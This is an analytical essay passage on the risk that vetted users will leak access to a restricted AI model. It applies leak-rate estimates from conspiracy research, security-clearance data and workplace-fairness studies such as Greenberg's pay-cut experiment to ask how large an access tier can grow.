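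The security chief David Lindner argued after the Mythos incident that a leak had been nearly inevitable, because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. "The more they add to this elite group," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, the more likely a leak became. His point about numbers generally holds, but this incident is poor evidence for it. The hobbyists reportedly got in through an evaluation contractor on the day of the announcement, so they might well have succeeded even if Anthropic had chosen four partners instead of 40.

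Growth also changes the average *p*, which banks with strict device rules may lower and careless firms will raise.

### Estimating *p* from exposed secrets

One of the few attempts to measure *p* comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) examined whether a huge group could hide something like a faked Moon landing. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. This gives a lower bound for *p* of 1 − (1 − ln 2 / *t*)^(1/*N*), where *t* is the number of years the secret lasted and *N* is the number of people he assumed knew it.

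The last column applies each estimate to an AI tier of 2,000 people, using the formula from the start of this section.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Yearly *p* per person | Yearly chance of a leak among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.8% |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.8% |
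| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 39% |

The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest, so a company could use these figures to justify almost any size of tier.

A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that Grimes's equation let the chance of exposure fall over time when conspirators died off, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes fixed the equation in a *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), which left his results for groups of constant size unchanged. Another reader objected that nobody could get a general value of *p* from three cases that differed so much. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

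Grimes's formula also wrongly uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. Since that chance can't exceed one, the modeled chance of exposure takes about three years to reach 95%, even if the whole world knows the secret. The error is small for the group sizes in the table but would matter for a very large or leaky tier.

Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) raises two deeper objections. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which inflates his estimate of *p*. He also counted all or nearly all of an institution's staff, when far fewer people may have known the secret, and this pushes the estimate down. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the second was larger, but nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have survived. The Tuskegee researchers also published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly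 a secret in the usual sense.

The best lesson for an AI company from Grimes is to count only the people who can use the restricted model. A member company with 100,000 employees and 25 seats adds 25 to *N*, and perhaps a few more if its administrators can create logins or read the output.

### Leaks by people with clearances

Security clearances offer a much larger group to study. About 4.2 million people were eligible for a US clearance in October 2019, and 2.9 million of them had access to classified information, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives 5.4 million for October 2022, but that figure also includes people eligible for sensitive positions. For the Defense Department, ClearanceJobs reports about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million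 had access. These figures are all approximate, since GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it examined was inaccurate or incomplete.

If 2.9 million people leaked at the invented rate of 0.0005, there would be almost 1,500 leaks a year. Grimes's lowest estimate would give 12. Leaks that become world news happen perhaps a few times a decade, and even one a year would mean a *p* of about one in three million.

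People with clearances may leak more often than this suggests, because spies try not to be noticed and small lapses rarely make the news. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* reports that government inspectors documented 815 security violations in more than 4,600 reviews of contractor facilities in fiscal 2025. Many of these were probably not leaks. Before comparing its own record with this one, an AI company has to decide whether to count a shared password that no outsider used.

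Two of the best-known leakers had very different motives. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. He said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance and decide whether to allow it. A House committee later emphasized that he had begun copying files in bulk two weeks after he was reprimanded over a dispute with managers, though his supporters reject the committee's account. The NSA told Congress that Snowden had captured a password that a colleague typed into his computer. Snowden denies stealing passwords.

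Jack Teixeira was a young IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with small groups on Discord. By most accounts he wanted to impress and inform his online friends. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Air Force investigators found that some of his superiors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it properly.

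Granting clearances more fairly would not have stopped either of them, because both already had clearances. If the committee was right about Snowden's motives, better treatment at work might have changed what he did. If his own account was true, the NSA could have kept him loyal only by changing what it did to other people. An AI company could face the same problem if an employee or partner believed it was wrongly keeping a useful tool from the public.

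The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members can lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this to Snowden, arguing that he lost a lot but turned out to gain even more. The idea is sensible but hard to use in vetting, because outsiders can't easily tell what a person finds rewarding, and few vetters would have guessed that someone would risk 15 years in prison to impress a chat group.

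### Greenberg's pay-cut study

Ordinary workplaces are an easier place to study whether unfair treatment makes people less trustworthy, because theft there is common enough to measure. After losing two large contracts, a manufacturer in the American Midwest avoided layoffs by cutting pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) used these pay cuts to test whether a good explanation would reduce theft.

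At one of the two plants, chosen at random, the company's president spent about 90 minutes with the workers. He apologized, showed charts of the company's cash flow, explained that the pay cut would prevent layoffs, and answered questions for about an hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes, gave little explanation, and left to catch a plane. A third plant had no pay cut and served as a comparison.

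Staff from headquarters took inventory every week for 30 weeks, covering the periods before, during and after the cut. They measured the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that had gone missing without a known reason. They didn't know what Greenberg was testing. These were the averages during the pay cut:

| Plant | Stock missing | Compared with the plant without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, little explanation | 8.9% | 2.4 times |
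| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1.5 times |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | – |

The three plants had similar losses before the cut and again after it ended. If the plant without a cut shows what would have happened anyway, the full explanation prevented about 60% of the extra losses. Workers who got it felt no more underpaid than before, though their pay was cut by the same percentage as at the plant with little explanation. At that plant, 12 of 52 workers quit during the cut, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

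The main weakness is that each condition had only one plant, so something else about the badly informed plant, such as a looser attitude to theft, could have made its workers react more strongly. Greenberg also changed several things at once, so the effect could have come from the information, the apology or the president's presence. He couldn't link the missing stock to individual workers or tell whether they wanted the goods or wanted to hurt the company.

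### Other research on unfairness and misconduct

Later research broadly supports Greenberg but rarely has such a good measure of theft. A 2001 meta-analysis by Yochi Cohen-Charash and Paul Spector combined results from 190 samples, covering almost 65,000 people. It found that counterproductive behavior at work, such as theft and sabotage, was related mainly to how fair people thought the procedures were. In *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, workers' views of procedures helped explain how much theft they saw, but their views of pay and other outcomes did not.

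These correlations can't establish that unfairness causes theft. People who steal may call their employer unfair to excuse the theft, and managers at a badly run restaurant may both treat staff arbitrarily and fail to lock the storeroom.

Experiments can rule this out, though the stakes are usually tiny. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes work by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Scott Rick. They paid people either 5 or 25 cents for each point they claimed on a trivia quiz, and told some of them about the other rate. Low pay led to more cheating when people knew that others could earn more. If this applies to AI access, a tester with Defense Access might resent the limits more after reading what Red Team Access allows. Publishing clear rules for each tier could therefore have an awkward side effect, but hiding the tiers would be worse for applicants.

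Studies of computer security are more relevant. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems, mostly at companies, and reported in 2005 that 84% had acted at least partly out of revenge. Most were former employees or contractors. But the study covered only saboteurs, and many employees with grievances never harm anyone. An earlier study by the same researchers found that most insiders in banking and finance cases had acted for money.

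Paul Benjamin Lowry and colleagues surveyed 553 employees in 2015 about new security rules at work. Those who thought their employer had explained the rules well tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more reported less computer misuse in response to the rules. An AI company would hope for this result, but it relies on people admitting to misuse in a survey.

### Why vetted AI users may be different

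The people who lost pay in Greenberg's study were also able to steal, but in tiered AI access the people with the strongest complaint usually have no access to leak. Unfairness to them would have to cause leaks indirectly, for example by leading an approved user to lend a login to a friend the provider has refused. Approved users could also be treated unfairly themselves, if the provider wrongly blocks their work or suddenly withdraws a capability.

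The harm also falls on different people. A factory worker who steals a drill hurts the employer who cut his pay, while a penetration tester who sells an exploit mostly hurts strangers who had nothing to do with his treatment. Resentment toward Anthropic seems more likely to explain carelessness with its security rules than helping someone attack a hospital.

How much a user could gain from a leak may also matter. The business magazine strategy+business reports on a study in which better pay reduced theft in everyday shops and restaurants. The researchers didn't expect this to hold in casinos or jewelry stores, where a single theft can make someone rich. An unpatched flaw in widely used software can sell for a large sum, so fair treatment may do little to stop a vetted user willing to sell one.

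Finally, many leaks are accidents. Malware can steal a user's key just as easily whether or not the user likes the program. Fair treatment could still help a little if it makes people more willing to follow tedious rules or report a lost laptop promptly.

### People left outside

Exclusion might also cause leaks by increasing demand from people outside the tier. A tester who was refused access could borrow a colleague's login, and the colleague might lend it more willingly if the refusal seemed arbitrary. A refused company could go to another supplier, and a refused government could pay for a national model.

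People who can't get a tool sometimes look for another way to get one. Staff at Hugging Face switched to an open model when commercial filters blocked their investigation, virologists used a resale platform that hid their location, and foreign programmers wrote their own encryption in the 1990s. But they may simply have needed the tool, and none of these cases shows that unfairness increased demand. A criminal would still want a stolen key even if the decision to refuse them access was fair.

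The rest is conjecture. No study seems to have measured how many refused applicants borrow vetted accounts. European politicians have called for more independence from American AI, but governments want a national model for many reasons besides access to Mythos, and building one takes years and a lot of money. If such a model matched a restricted one, that would be diffusion rather than leakage, though it would still shorten the tier's lead.

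The model can be extended to include outside demand. Suppose *M* people have a legitimate need for a tool and the provider admits *N* of them. Each admitted person has a chance *a* of causing a leak in a year without outside pressure, and each excluded person has a chance *b* of getting in through someone else's account. The expected number of leaks is then *aN* + *b*(*M* − *N*). Admitting one more person adds *a* to this number and subtracts *b*, so widening the tier reduces expected leaks only if *b* is larger than *a*.

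For example, suppose *M* is 10,000 and *a* is 0.0005. If *b* is 0.001, expanding the tier from 2,000 to 4,000 people reduces the expected leaks from 9 to 8 a year. If *b* is 0.0001, the same change raises them from 1.8 to 2.6.

These leaks aren't equally bad, because an honest tester with a borrowed login is much less dangerous than a criminal with a stolen one. A provider could roughly estimate *b* by recording which devices people apply from and checking whether any used by refused applicants later appear on vetted accounts. This would miss anyone who switched devices, and the provider would have to tell applicants that it keeps these records.

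### What it would take to double a tier

Leaving outside demand aside, doubling a tier of 2,000 people raises the expected leaks from one to two a year if the average *p* stays at 0.0005. To keep them at one, the average *p* would have to halve to 0.00025. If the first 2,000 people leak as often as before, they will still account for one expected leak a year, so even unusually careful newcomers wouldn't be enough unless they never leaked. The existing members would have to become more careful too.

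Fairness alone probably couldn't achieve this. In Greenberg's study, losses were 36% lower at the plant that got a full explanation than at the one that got little explanation. If good explanations reduced every kind of leak by that much, which they can't, the tier could grow to about 3,100 people without more leaks.

Suppose instead that one leak in five is deliberate in a tier where nobody feels badly treated, and that bad treatment multiplies only those leaks. With Greenberg's ratios, explaining a painful decision properly would cut total leaks by about 14%, so the tier could admit about 300 more people without leaking more than before. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what share of leaks is deliberate. Stricter login rules could cut leaks by much more if stolen keys cause most of them.

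Keeping the number of leaks constant may be the wrong goal, because admitting another person is worthwhile whenever the benefit is greater than *p* times the harm of a typical leak. If *p* is 0.0005, the provider should refuse only when a leak would do more than 2,000 times as much harm as the new member's access does good. A leaked login that the provider closes within days would rarely do that much harm compared with the good done by a member who protects a hospital network. A leaked method for making a virus more contagious could easily do more, so a biology tier should stay smaller than a cybersecurity tier even if its members are equally reliable.

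The provider can also reduce the harm per leak by giving newcomers fewer capabilities, as Anthropic does by limiting individuals to Defense Access.

### When fairness and security conflict

Widening a tier helps with both unfairness and leakage if the newcomers were already borrowing accounts, or if they need only capabilities that would do little harm if leaked. Fairness and security conflict when a good applicant needs the full capability but can't protect it. For example, a small testing firm may have excellent staff but no managed devices. A provider could offer such a firm a secure online workspace, which would cost money but reduce the need to choose between excluding the firm and risking leaks.

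Giving reasons for a refusal usually helps both fairness and leak prevention, and it supports Leventhal's rule that someone should be able to correct a wrong decision. An honest applicant who learns that a certificate has expired can renew it and has less reason to borrow an account. The two goals conflict when the reason would expose an intelligence source or show a dishonest applicant which document to forge. A polite but untrue explanation can also backfire, because, as Greenberg warns, explanations work only when people see them as honest and not manipulative.

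Monitoring is harder to judge. An alert that a key is being used from two countries protects the key's owner as well as the provider. The Performance Accountability Council reports that automated checks on people with clearances keep finding useful information that agencies didn't have. But these checks rely heavily on records of events like arrests, whereas the warning signs about Teixeira came from people who worked with him. Colleagues are more likely to report a concern if they trust the organization to investigate it fairly.

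Monitoring makes a tier less fair when a false alarm locks out an honest tester for weeks, or when a provider stores sensitive research questions that it doesn't need. It can also be unfair if it covers some members less closely than others. Applying Anthropic's newer security terms to its oldest members too would be fairer to newcomers and would probably reduce leaks, although it would mean some extra work for the oldest members.
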